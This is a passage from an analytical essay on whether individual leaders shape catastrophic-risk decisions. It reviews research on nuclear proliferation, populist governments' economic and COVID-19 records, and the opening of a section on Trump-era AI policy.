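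Hymans thinks that an oppositional nationalist taking power is almost enough by itself to start a nuclear weapons programme. The country also needs some nuclear experience and fairly intense dealings with its rival, and the leader needs reasonable control of the government. In his view, all leaders lack the information to calculate properly whether to build nuclear weapons, so their decisions express how they see their nation. He therefore does not regard oppositional nationalists as less rational than other leaders.

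### Four countries that could have built it

Hymans tested the theory on two countries that built the bomb and two that did not. All four had the technical capacity, a stronger regional rival and an influential nuclear bureaucracy, three common explanations for why countries seek nuclear weapons.

| Country | Technical capacity from | Stronger regional rival | Decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
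| France | 1950 | Soviet Union | 1954 |
| India | 1958 | China | 1998 |
| Australia | 1961 | China | None |
| Argentina | 1961 | Brazil and the United Kingdom | None |

In France, Pierre Mendès France decided to build nuclear weapons in 1954, during a premiership of less than eight months. Hymans classes him as an oppositional nationalist whose main fear was Germany, which was about to rearm. India waited 40 years after it had the capacity to build them. Its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had a proud but less hostile idea of the nation, and this idea remained dominant among Indian leaders into the 1990s. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a Hindu nationalist with a much more hostile view of Pakistan, ordered nuclear tests within two months of taking office in 1998.

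Argentina's leaders were proud of their nuclear industry and resisted the NPT, but they saw Brazil as a competitor rather than a mortal enemy. American officials had suspected them of wanting a bomb since the late 1940s. Officials also worried about Australia, which the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed in 1963 among eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, backed a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, but he lost office before it was built and his successor shelved it.

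The pattern fits the theory, but four countries are a small sample, and the Indian case depends on which decision is treated as the decision to build the bomb. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which its government described as peaceful. Other researchers date India's pursuit of the bomb from 1964. If they are right, leaders from Nehru's tradition began the programme, and the change of leader in 1998 explains less. Hymans acknowledges that the 1998 date is open to question.

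The theory also becomes circular if a researcher infers from the fact that leaders built a bomb that they were fearful and proud. Hymans avoids this in principle by assuming that leaders arrive in office with a settled idea of the nation, which researchers can look for in earlier speeches and writings. Knowing what a leader later did may still affect how a researcher reads them.

### Former rebels

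Political scientists have often avoided studying leaders because, as Byman and Pollack describe, many thought individuals too varied to support any general rule. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) used the records of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 to test whether former rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The study classed leaders as former rebels if they had tried to overthrow a government before taking office. The group includes the Chinese revolutionary Mao Zedong, but also Nehru, who was non-violent, and Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation of France. Each leader contributed one observation for each year in office, weighted by the number of days served that year. About 36% of these observations involved a former rebel, and about 3% involved a country trying to build nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, countries were trying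 to build them in 8.4% of the observations for former rebels and 2.2% of those for other leaders.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). They accounted for how the leader came to power, recent civil war, democracy, the number of neighbouring countries, alliances, wealth, trade, civilian nuclear agreements and membership of the NPT.

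In this version, the coefficient for rebel experience is 2.089, so being a former rebel multiplies the odds of pursuing the bomb by e^2.089, or about 8. An otherwise typical leader with no rebel past has about a 4% chance of pursuing it in a given year, or odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 1 to 3, a 25% chance. With unrounded figures, the former rebel is 6.42 times as likely to pursue the bomb. In *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), which summarises the published version, Fuhrmann and Horowitz put the figure at five times.

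The multiple depends on the country's starting point. For West Germany in 1974, the model gave a 28% chance under the actual chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and a 76% chance under an imaginary former rebel, less than three times as high. For Ukraine in 1994, the published model gave 9% and 38%. The 4% and 25% figures are for leaders who have just taken office, when a new programme is most likely, so they overstate the chance in an average year.

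Fuhrmann and Horowitz offer two reasons for the link between rebel experience and pursuing nuclear weapons. People who have fought for control of a state know how easily a government can fall, so they value independence and distrust an ally's promise of protection. They have also taken a deadly risk and won, which may make other gambles look safer. Alliances seemed to discourage other leaders from pursuing the bomb but not former rebels, which supports the first reason. Fuhrmann and Horowitz say they cannot tell which reason matters more.

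The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because only 41 of the 1,322 leaders, in 16 countries, pursued the bomb. Of these, 29 were former rebels, and 14 of the 29 governed France or Yugoslavia, where the wartime resistance produced a generation of politicians. Seven French leaders continued the same programme, so their decisions were not independent. The link holds without those two countries, and also when the analysis covers only the start of a programme. With one observation per leader, though, rebel experience multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 8, and the estimate is less certain.

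### Risk-takers and foreign students

Park (2023), in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, examined about 1,400 leaders from the same period and used their backgrounds to estimate how willing they were to take risks. Leaders were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had grown up poor, served in the armed forces, had international experience or studied a subject other than economics, which Park associates with caution.

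Park's main example is the South Korean president Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961 and sought a nuclear bomb in the 1970s. Researchers usually explain his programme by North Korean aggression and doubts about American protection. But North Korea threatened the South for decades, American troops also left in other periods, and no other South Korean president pursued the bomb. Park Chung-hee had grown up poor and was known for taking impulsive risks. The comparison with other presidents makes a good case that danger alone was not enough to prompt the programme, though it cannot show which of his many unusual qualities made the difference.

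A third group of researchers, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), found in *Who Pursues the Bomb?* that leaders who had attended university in a Western country were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. However, leaders who had studied in a Western country with nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though still less likely to pursue chemical and biological ones. The researchers left the United States, Britain and France out of the sample because future leaders had gone there to study.

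Matsuura and colleagues think the students learned different lessons about the two kinds of weapon. Students in nuclear powers could see the status and security that the bomb seemed to bring, and they met few people who considered it unthinkable. The same societies strongly condemned chemical and biological weapons. The opposite results help rule out some other explanations. For example, if students from ambitious families were simply more aggressive, we would expect them to want every kind of weapon.

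However, a country with a nuclear programme may have less need of chemical weapons, which have been called the poor man's atomic bomb. The opposite results could therefore come from countries substituting one weapon for the other, whatever their leaders learned at university. India also shows that a leader's education is only loosely related to individual decisions. Lal Bahadur Shastri studied in India and Indira Gandhi at Oxford, but researchers record both as pursuing nuclear weapons.

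These studies all draw on the same few nuclear programmes. Park Chung-hee's case supports both the theory about rebels and the theory about risk, so the two results confirm each other less than they would if they came from different countries. With so few programmes and so many facts in each leader's biography, researchers who test enough traits are also likely to find some that match nuclear decisions by chance.

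### Is the leader a symptom?

In 2013 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked in the title of an article, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* The second question is harder to answer, because the same circumstances can shape both who leads a country and what it decides. A country that has just survived an occupation or a civil war has reason to want a powerful weapon. It also has many former fighters in politics, and its people may prefer a leader who promises never to depend on foreigners. If that leader builds the weapon, a different leader might have done the same.

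A gap as wide as the one Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimated could appear even if leaders had no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are in serious danger and that half of those pursue nuclear weapons, whoever governs them, while none of the 80 safe countries do. If former rebels lead 16 of the endangered countries and 14 of the safe ones, 8 of the 30 former rebels (27%) would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 2 of the 70 other leaders (3%).

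Comparing only the endangered countries would reveal the mistake, because half of them seek the bomb under either kind of leader. Controlling for danger in a statistical model can also correct it, provided that researchers can measure danger. Fuhrmann and Horowitz mainly used a count of neighbouring countries, which is a crude measure. They preferred it to a measure of military disputes because former rebels start more disputes, so controlling for them might remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The link between former rebels and seeking the bomb remained when they used disputes and long-running rivalries instead.

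They also compared different leaders of the same country, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography. The link remained strong, though this comparison drops every country that never pursued the bomb, shrinking the sample from 6,949 observations to 621. The link also held when they matched former rebels with other leaders in similar circumstances, and when they looked only at leaders who had come to power by regular means such as elections.

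These checks make it unlikely that coups, civil wars or a country's permanent circumstances explain the whole result. They are less able to rule out a sudden rise in danger that both brings a defiant leader to power and prompts a weapons programme within a year or two, because a count of borders would not capture that change.

A leader's personal motives can also come from the situation. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives. Other dictators may therefore have a personal interest in keeping their own programmes, and a cautious dictator would have this incentive as much as a reckless one.

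### What happens when a leader dies

Researchers would ideally assign leaders to countries at random. The closest substitute is a change of leader for reasons unrelated to the country's condition, but most changes are related to it. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains that coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader would therefore confuse the cause of the change with its effect.

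Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be close to random. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they gathered records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since the Second World War, including 65 who died in office of natural causes and 12 who died in accidents. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, so Jones and Olken concluded that leaders do affect growth.

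Their study concerns economic growth and does not identify which qualities of a leader matter. But it counts against the general claim that leaders are only symptoms, because each country's circumstances were much the same just before and after its leader's death. In a later study, they applied similar reasoning to assassination attempts, where a small accident can decide whether the leader survives. Olken (2012), in *Leaders*, calls such cases natural experiments.

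A close election can serve the same purpose. The US Supreme Court settled the 2000 election in favour of George W. Bush over Al Gore. Batten Magazine argues that any president would probably have invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of 2001, but that Gore would probably not have invaded Iraq. This is a reasoned guess about one election. With hundreds of close elections, researchers could compare different kinds of narrow winners, but countries considering a nuclear bomb have held too few of them.

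Deaths in office are also too rare for a statistical test on nuclear weapons, but some individual cases are informative. Fuhrmann and Horowitz record no pursuit of the bomb under Nehru, who died in May 1964, but his successor, Shastri, began work on nuclear explosives. Shastri died suddenly in January 1966, and under Indira Gandhi the pursuit lapsed that year and resumed in 1972. These changes suggest that the leader mattered, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964, five months after Nehru's death, and nobody can know how he would have reacted. Nehru and Shastri were both former rebels, so rebel experience cannot explain the difference between them.

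President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 allows another comparison, because his successor, Lyndon Johnson, faced the same Chinese nuclear programme with many of the same advisers. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark used archives to show that Kennedy, who was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, considered a range of military options against the programme. Johnson was more optimistic about living with nuclear-armed rivals, and those options seem to have disappeared on the eve of China's first test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). But Kennedy only considered an attack, and Johnson had an election to fight in 1964, so the case is better evidence about what leaders are willing to discuss than about what they do.

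### When disposition matters most

Hymans draws on the political scientist Ole Holsti's list of situations in which a leader's beliefs should affect decisions most directly. These are situations where the information is ambiguous, no routine covers the case, the event comes as a surprise, the decision requires planning far ahead, or the person deciding is at the top of government and faces few constraints. A decision to build a nuclear weapon usually meets all of these conditions except surprise.

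Nuclear decisions are unusually centralised even in democracies. Because governments keep weapons programmes secret, a prime minister may not need parliament's consent to build a bomb, though they would need it for a tax. A leader who holds office briefly can also have a lasting effect. Mendès France governed with a divided parliament, and his decision outlasted him. According to Hymans, such decisions tend to last because people become more committed to a difficult choice once they have made it, and because officials with a budget and a goal carry on until somebody stops them.

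Evidence is mixed on whether leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints, as in autocracies. Jones and Olken found that leaders affected growth most in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' effects on growth and found that leaders with statistically significant effects were no more common in non-democracies than in democracies. Growth is also an imperfect guide to leaders' influence over technology, because it depends on millions of people, whereas one leader can order the start of a nuclear programme.

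A leader's disposition should matter less for routine decisions and for carrying out a plan. In 1969, India's atomic energy commission decided without Indira Gandhi's permission to build a small reactor. Park Chung-hee wanted a nuclear bomb but never got one. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found that a rebel past influenced leaders most early in their time in office, and that the country's institutions mattered more later. Companies develop AI largely outside government, so decisions about it may meet fewer of Holsti's conditions.

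### The argument about malevolent leaders

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, worry about a smaller group of leaders. In a 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, they define malevolence by traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain). They note that dictators who seem to have had such traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were responsible for some of the worst catastrophes in history.

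Their argument has three steps. People with these traits are often strongly drawn to power and willing to do what it takes to get it. Once in power, they make wars and other disasters more likely, because they care little about the victims and find it hard to cooperate. Advanced technology could then make the harm permanent. Earlier tyrants died and their regimes changed, but a ruler who controlled very powerful AI might prevent any successor from undoing the damage. Even a small chance of such a ruler would therefore justify a good deal of preventive work.

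Research on nuclear weapons supports only part of this argument. It suggests that individuals can affect decisions with enormous consequences, particularly when one person decides, but not that malevolent people make most of the dangerous decisions. Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein pursued the bomb, but so did Mendès France, Israel's David Ben-Gurion and Britain's Clement Attlee. The fear and pride that Hymans describes are ordinary emotions, and a person can take great risks out of patriotism. Althaus and Baumann are more concerned with how a cruel ruler would use such power, and the history of nuclear weapons offers little evidence about that.

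### Could anybody identify them in time?

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that detect malevolent traits even in skilled liars, and suggest that such tests might one day help to screen people for very powerful positions. Park makes the more modest proposal that American intelligence agencies build profiles of foreign leaders and use these to predict the leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies.

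Any such test would raise many false alarms because dangerous leaders are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everybody else. It would flag 16 malevolent candidates and 98 harmless ones, so about six in seven of the people flagged would be harmless. Using rebel experience as a predictor would also raise many false alarms, because even in the 1980s former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in fewer than one in ten of their years in office.

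Judging personality from a distance would add errors. Analysts rarely examine a leader in person, so they rely on speeches that others may have written, memoirs meant to flatter, and stories told by enemies. Hindsight makes the task look easier than it is. A biographer who knows that Park Chung-hee secretly sought a nuclear bomb will notice his impulsive decisions and may overlook his cautious ones.

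A leader's past can also mislead people about the present. Many American officials saw Saddam Hussein as the driving force behind Iraq's weapons programmes, and this belief contributed to the invasion of 2003. They were right about his earlier behaviour, since he was a former rebel who had pursued nuclear weapons from 1979 to 1991. His disposition had probably changed very little by 2003, but he had far less opportunity to act on it because United Nations inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The invaders found no active one.

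Screening would be even more dangerous in domestic politics. In 1964 an American magazine published a survey in which more than 1,000 psychiatrists declared the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit for office without having examined him. He sued and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they had not examined. In the Soviet Union, where the state controlled the diagnosis, psychiatrists confined healthy dissidents to hospitals. A malevolent ruler would be especially willing to use an official test against opponents.

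Affective polarisation also makes it difficult to test leaders honestly for psychopathy. Partisans who distrust the other party would readily believe that its leader was a psychopath, but would dismiss the same finding about their own leader as a political attack. A panel that barred a popular candidate would also overrule voters, and a populist could plausibly present this as the corrupt elite protecting itself.

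Limits on what any leader can do alone do not require anyone to diagnose the leader. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anybody else's consent. Requiring a second official to agree to a first strike would restrain a cruel president, and also a frightened or badly informed one. The drawback is that it would restrain wise presidents too. A country would also have to adopt the rule before a dangerous leader took office, because such a leader would be the least likely to accept it.

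## Do populist governments handle catastrophic risks worse?

Countries with populist leaders have had slower economic growth than comparable countries, and more deaths in the first year of COVID-19. The economic evidence is fairly strong, while the pandemic evidence is mixed. On nuclear weapons, scholars rely mostly on arguments and individual cases. It is unclear how much of the harm comes from populist ideas, because many populist leaders have also weakened courts and taken personal control of decisions.

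### Leigh's four reasons

Andrew Leigh, an Australian Labor politician and former economics professor, argues in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* that populism makes existential risks worse. He relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Leigh calculates that if the risk stayed that high, humanity would have only a one in six chance of reaching the year 3000. Ord's estimate is subjective, but the argument about populism does not depend on the exact number.

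In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Christopher Coyne sets out Andrew Leigh's argument that private citizens underestimate extreme events, so governments have to prepare for pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and dangerous AI. Leigh gives four reasons why populists do this badly. They distrust experts, whom they see as part of the elite, and so ignore warnings. They attack government agencies and the media, which makes it harder to carry out a policy or inform the public. Their suspicion of foreigners and international bodies prevents cooperation on problems that no country can solve alone. They also gain from keeping voters angry at an enemy within, which gives them little reason to spend time on dangers decades away.

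Leigh's own evidence in *How Populism Imperils the Planet* (2021) is mostly about climate change. Leigh reports that right-wing populists hold 15% of seats in the European Parliament but cast about half of the votes against climate and energy resolutions, so they are nearly six times as likely as other members to vote against them. But only a third of Europe's 21 largest right-wing populist parties deny climate change outright.

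He also claims that "virtually all climate deniers are populists". The same article classes 52% of Republicans in the House of Representatives as climate deniers, so the claim holds only if roughly half of House Republicans were populists. Even if true, a claim about climate deniers is little evidence of how a typical populist governs. These figures all concern the right, so we cannot use them to separate populism from conservative views on energy and regulation.

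### Slower growth under populists

The most thorough study of populists in power is about the economy. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) used 770 academic books, chapters and articles to classify almost 1,500 leaders of 60 countries since 1900. Fifty-one leaders met their definition of a populist, which is based on Mudde's.

Populists often win after a financial crisis, when growth would be poor whoever governed. To allow for this, Funke and colleagues built a "doppelgänger" for each populist-led country, a weighted mixture of countries that never had a populist leader. An algorithm might find that 50% of one country, 30% of a second and 20% of a third together match the real country's income almost exactly over the 15 years before the populist took office. The mixture's income after that date is then an estimate of what the real country's income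 would have been without the populist.

Suppose that over the next 15 years income per person rises from 100 to 130 in the mixture but only to 117 in the real country. The real country has grown, but its income is 10% lower than it would have been, which matches the average loss that Funke and colleagues found. The gap began to appear two or three years after the populist took office, so a populist may look successful for most of a first term.

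The method works only if the country and its doppelgänger would have continued along the same path without a populist taking power. The two were similar even in ways the algorithm had not tried to match. About 38% of both the populist-led countries and their doppelgängers had had a banking crisis in the previous five years, compared with 20% of the wider pool of countries, and their courts, elections and media had followed similar trends. When the researchers pretended that a populist had taken over in countries where none had, the resulting gap was a quarter to a third as large as the real one.

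However, the average populist spell in office lasted only 5.5 years, so the 15-year figure often includes years under other leaders. Some of the loss may come from damage that continued after the populist left office, and some from successors' mistakes. Left-wing populists account for most of the loss in the main analysis, though right-wing populists' countries also fell behind. A few populists, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia, oversaw lasting growth.

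These results give some support to two of Leigh's reasons. Trade and financial links with other countries declined under populists, and so did the independence of courts and the press. But the study did not examine whether populists ignored experts. Slow growth is also a different kind of failure from a catastrophe, and a government that manages the economy badly might still buy the right vaccine.

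### Deaths in the first year of COVID-19

COVID-19 was a more direct test, because almost every government faced the same danger at about the same time. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) compared 42 large economies, 11 of them with populist governments, using weekly data from 2020. It measured excess mortality, the percentage by which deaths exceed the number expected from previous years. Unlike a country's count of COVID-19 deaths, this measure doesn't depend on how many people the country tests.

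Excess mortality averaged 17.6% in the countries with populist governments and 8.2% in the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between countries, according to the Kiel Institute, where some of them worked. The data are limited, however, despite including thousands of weekly figures. India had no usable figures for deaths, which left ten populist-led countries, and Turkey's figures covered only Istanbul. Weekly figures from the same country are also not independent, since a hospital system's poor preparation persists from one week to the next.

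Bayerlein and colleagues expected populist governments to do less against Covid-19 and their citizens to take fewer precautions. Populist governments instead scored higher on average than others on a standard index of containment and health measures. The researchers thought that some governments had used the emergency to gain power, so they subtracted a second index, which measured violations of democratic standards. After this adjustment, populist governments averaged 37.6 and the others 44.4.

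This adjustment assumes that violating democratic standards cancels out health measures. A government that closed schools and censored journalists would lose points for the censorship, even though the closures might still have slowed the virus. The measure of citizens' behaviour has a similar problem. Movement hardly differed between the two groups until the researchers multiplied it by the share of virus tests that came back positive. If people in two countries moved about equally, those in the country with more infection would appear less careful. More infection also leads to more deaths, so the adjusted measure would partly predict deaths even if behaviour made no difference.

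They also found, more convincingly, that non-populist governments tightened their measures as the virus spread, while populist governments' measures did not follow its spread and were weaker when infection was high. We would expect this from leaders who paid little attention to their scientific advisers, though it could also reflect slow or poorly informed administrations.

Other researchers found less difference. A team at the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, first found that health infrastructure and trust between people predicted COVID-19 deaths, but that populism did not. By July 2021 their estimated link between populism and deaths had grown, but it just missed statistical significance. Meyer, who studied populism at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, used WZB data with a slightly different list of populists and different controls, and found almost 800 extra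 deaths a month under populist leaders, which was just significant. The result is fragile because such small choices can change whether it is significant.

He found no overall difference in how strict populists' policies were, because some did much less than other governments and some did more.

| Populist leaders' early response | Countries | Strictness of policy, compared with other governments (100-point scale) | Extra cases a month |
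|---|---|---|---|
| Downplayed the virus | Belarus, Brazil, Mexico, Nicaragua, United States | About 13 points lower | About 64,000, not statistically significant |
| Took it seriously but violated democratic norms | Hungary, India, Philippines, Poland, Turkey | About 6 points higher | About 41,000 |
| Took it seriously and mostly kept to democratic norms | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovenia, Sri Lanka, Venezuela | No difference reported | No difference reported |

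Only five of these 18 leaders downplayed the virus, so Donald Trump and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro were not typical. The second group is the most surprising because its governments had stricter rules and still had more cases. Meyer suggests that some relaxed the rules too soon, or made exceptions for their own supporters. India's government imposed a harsh lockdown, then let a huge Hindu festival and political rallies go ahead shortly before a wave of deaths. If Meyer is right, the politics of division, Leigh's fourth reason, did more harm than contempt for experts.

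These comparisons use recorded cases and deaths, but *How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* warns that countries count deaths differently and that some of the data are unreliable. Totals also reflect large countries more than small ones. Bulgaria is in the group with no reported difference, but it ended up with one of the highest recorded death rates in the world.

### Populists with nuclear weapons

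Oliver Meier and Maren Vieluf argued in *Nonproliferation Review* in 2022 that "nationalist populists" increase nuclear dangers. Their cases were Trump, Boris Johnson in Britain, Narendra Modi in India and Vladimir Putin in Russia. *Is nationalist populism creating new nuclear dangers?* (Alvira, 2022) summarises the article and four replies.

Meier and Vieluf argue that populist leaders talk carelessly about nuclear weapons to please supporters at home, which could mislead a foreign government about their intentions. These leaders also make unpredictable decisions and reject cautious advice. They neglect alliances and treaties for short-term gains, and an ally that doubts America's promise of protection may consider building its own bomb. Meier and Vieluf conclude that we can no longer assume nuclear weapons are dangerous only in certain countries' hands.

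Jacques Hymans, whose theory of fearful and proud leaders influenced their article, replied that they were too lenient towards the people populists replace. He wrote that conventional leaders and defence officials had made the Cold War longer and more dangerous than necessary, so a populist's faults don't show that the establishment is safe.

Hymans also thought Meier and Vieluf had underestimated the danger from populists. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that an attack on any part of a country would bring retaliation. Hymans suggested that a populist might care less about an attack on a region that votes for the opposition, and an enemy who noticed this might be less afraid to threaten that region. A populist might also demand political concessions from domestic opponents before responding to a nuclear threat.

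His third concern is that attempts to restrain a populist could create new dangers. Near the end of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, responded to fears that Trump might launch a nuclear attack on China. Hymans took his response to mean that the armed forces would disobey if necessary. This might have prevented a disaster, but it also set a precedent for generals to overrule an elected president, and it could leave an enemy unsure who controlled the weapons. None of these ideas has been tested in a nuclear attack.

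The other replies questioned how much populism mattered. Rajeswari Rajagopalan pointed out that Modi's casual remarks about nuclear weapons had not changed India's official nuclear doctrine, and that no new country had sought the bomb because of such talk. She considered aggressive authoritarian states a greater danger. Michael Cohen doubted that the problem was new, since Richard Nixon, Charles de Gaulle, Mao Zedong and Indira Gandhi might also fit the description. Nina Tannenwald agreed that loose talk makes the use of nuclear weapons seem more normal, but observed that talk can also calm a crisis, as when Trump threatened North Korea and later declared that it was no longer a nuclear threat.

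Research on populists and war in general is no more conclusive. Roniger (2025), in *Populism, conflict and war*, examines Trump's second presidency, Modi, Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu, and argues that such leaders may become confrontational abroad unless institutions or circumstances restrain them. But he chose leaders who already had combative foreign policies, so his cases cannot show how often populists avoid conflict. He acknowledges that scholars have not settled whether populists are more belligerent than their predecessors. Solingen (2026), in *Effects of Populism on the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, lists populism among the pressures on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, along with great-power rivalry and changes in the world economy.

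### Do populists have different personalities?

Populists might govern differently because of their personalities rather than their ideas. The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Ferran Martínez i Coma asked experts to rate the personalities of candidates in elections around the world. The experts rated populists as less agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable than other candidates, but more extraverted and narcissistic.

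If these ratings are accurate, they give some reason for concern, because a disagreeable leader may find it hard to negotiate a treaty and an unstable one may be dangerous in a crisis. But the experts were judging from a distance. Benjamin Moffitt describes rude behaviour as part of the populist style, so a populist who insults opponents on television may be performing, and may be calm in private. The experts may also dislike populists, who often attack experts. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how populists behave in public than of how they would respond to a warning of nuclear attack, and averages are weak evidence about any one leader.

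### What populists might do better

Populists may notice dangers that established politicians and officials neglect. Coyne reminds Leigh that governments created the risk of nuclear war. He cites the historian Lawrence Wittner, who credits a worldwide disarmament movement of ordinary people with pressing governments not to use nuclear weapons. The movement shows that the public can be right to distrust specialists who have grown used to a risk, though it was not a populist government. Roniger also notes that populists have sometimes included groups that established parties ignored.

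Populist governments may also act faster, because they are less attached to normal procedures. The best example is Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. From May 2020 it paid companies to start manufacturing vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. The government risked wasting billions of dollars, but a successful vaccine would be ready months earlier. American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, whereas new vaccines had usually taken years.

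Britain, Israel and the United States, all of which Bayerlein and colleagues class as having populist governments in 2020, were among the fastest countries to vaccinate people in early 2021. Studies that stop at the end of 2020 miss this success. Some populist governments might therefore look better in a comparison of deaths over the whole pandemic.

The programme is weaker evidence that populism itself helps. It relied on the experts and companies that populists are supposed to distrust, and a former drug company executive ran it with an army general. Pfizer did not take the programme's research money, although a large advance order guaranteed it a buyer. Its German partner, BioNTech, also had support from the German government, which was not populist. Bolsonaro, also a populist, disparaged vaccines. A leader who can ignore procedure to start a good programme quickly can also stop one quickly.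 Trump's own administration later changed course, and in August 2025 his health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects using the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

Populists might also stand up to powerful companies, as some Republican populists did when they helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. But whether they do depends on which elite they oppose. Erdoğan in his early years, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Viktor Orbán in Hungary pursued business-friendly policies, according to Funke and colleagues.

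### How much of this is populism?

Critics complain that scholars apply the label "populist" selectively, to leaders they already dislike. Rajagopalan, for example, wondered why Meier and Vieluf left out China's Xi Jinping and the leaders of Pakistan. The pandemic studies also differ in which governments they class as populist. Bayerlein and colleagues class Britain and Slovakia as populist-led and Italy and Slovenia as non-populist, while Meyer lists Italy and Slovenia as populist-led but not Britain or Slovakia. With only ten populist-led countries in the comparison, replacing one with another whose excess mortality was 20 points lower would reduce the populist average by two points.

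The economic result is less vulnerable to this complaint. Funke and colleagues' classification matched two other lists of populists, which use similar definitions, in 86% and 91% of the cases they could compare. It matched two lists that take economic policy into account in 68% and 61% of cases. The main result held whichever list they used. But their classification depends on the work of scholars, many of whom knew how the leader's time in office had turned out. If scholars call failed leaders populist more readily than successful ones, populism will look more harmful than it is.

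Weak institutions could also produce both populist leaders and bad results. Comparison with the doppelgängers largely accounts for this in the years before a populist takes office, because their institutions had followed a similar path. It cannot separate the effects of populism from those of weakened institutions after that. A populist who weakens the courts may frighten investors, but a leader who did so without pitting the people against the elite might frighten them just as much.

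Right-wing policy explains withdrawals from international agreements much better than it explains the downplaying of COVID-19. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, which Leigh blames on populism, but George W. Bush, a conventional Republican, had also rejected the Kyoto climate treaty and left a missile defence treaty with Russia. Those who downplayed COVID-19 included the left-wing leaders Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change's *Pandemic Populism* found that the leaders who downplayed the virus held a mixture of populist views.

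Personal rule seems the most likely cause of the worst outcomes. Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus and Ortega controlled their governments so completely that nobody could overrule them when they dismissed the virus. Roniger similarly distinguishes "light" populists, who stay within constitutional limits, from "full-blown" ones, who change the rules and run foreign policy personally. A better test would compare populists who respected the courts and the press, populists who did not, and non-populists of both kinds. If populists did worse even where they accepted limits on their power, populist ideas would deserve more of the blame.

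The answer affects which remedies would help. Leigh recommends compulsory voting, weekend elections, ranked-choice ballots and independently drawn electoral districts, along with better civic education and respect for democratic norms. Coyne objects that voters might use the new system to elect a populist. He also warns that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, so a government that takes them to prevent a catastrophe could endanger democracy. If personal rule is the main problem, independent courts and legislatures would help more than changes to voting.

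## How far have individual leaders shaped AI policy?

Donald Trump has probably kept American AI policy more permissive than many other presidents would have after the same events. His own beliefs are hard to separate from the influence of the investors and executives around him. Since January 2025 he has mostly encouraged AI developers to be careful without requiring it. The alarming incidents of 2026 changed what his administration asked of companies but did little to make those requests compulsory. In 2023 Joe Biden and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak took a personal interest in AI, which seems to have made their governments act sooner.

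### Trump's decisions in order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025. It covered innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. It also included work on testing frontier models for national security risks. That month he also signed one order to promote exports of American AI and another to keep federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases".

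Congress twice failed to block state AI laws in 2025, so on 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said through his office in response that only Congress could override state laws with a national framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In December 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

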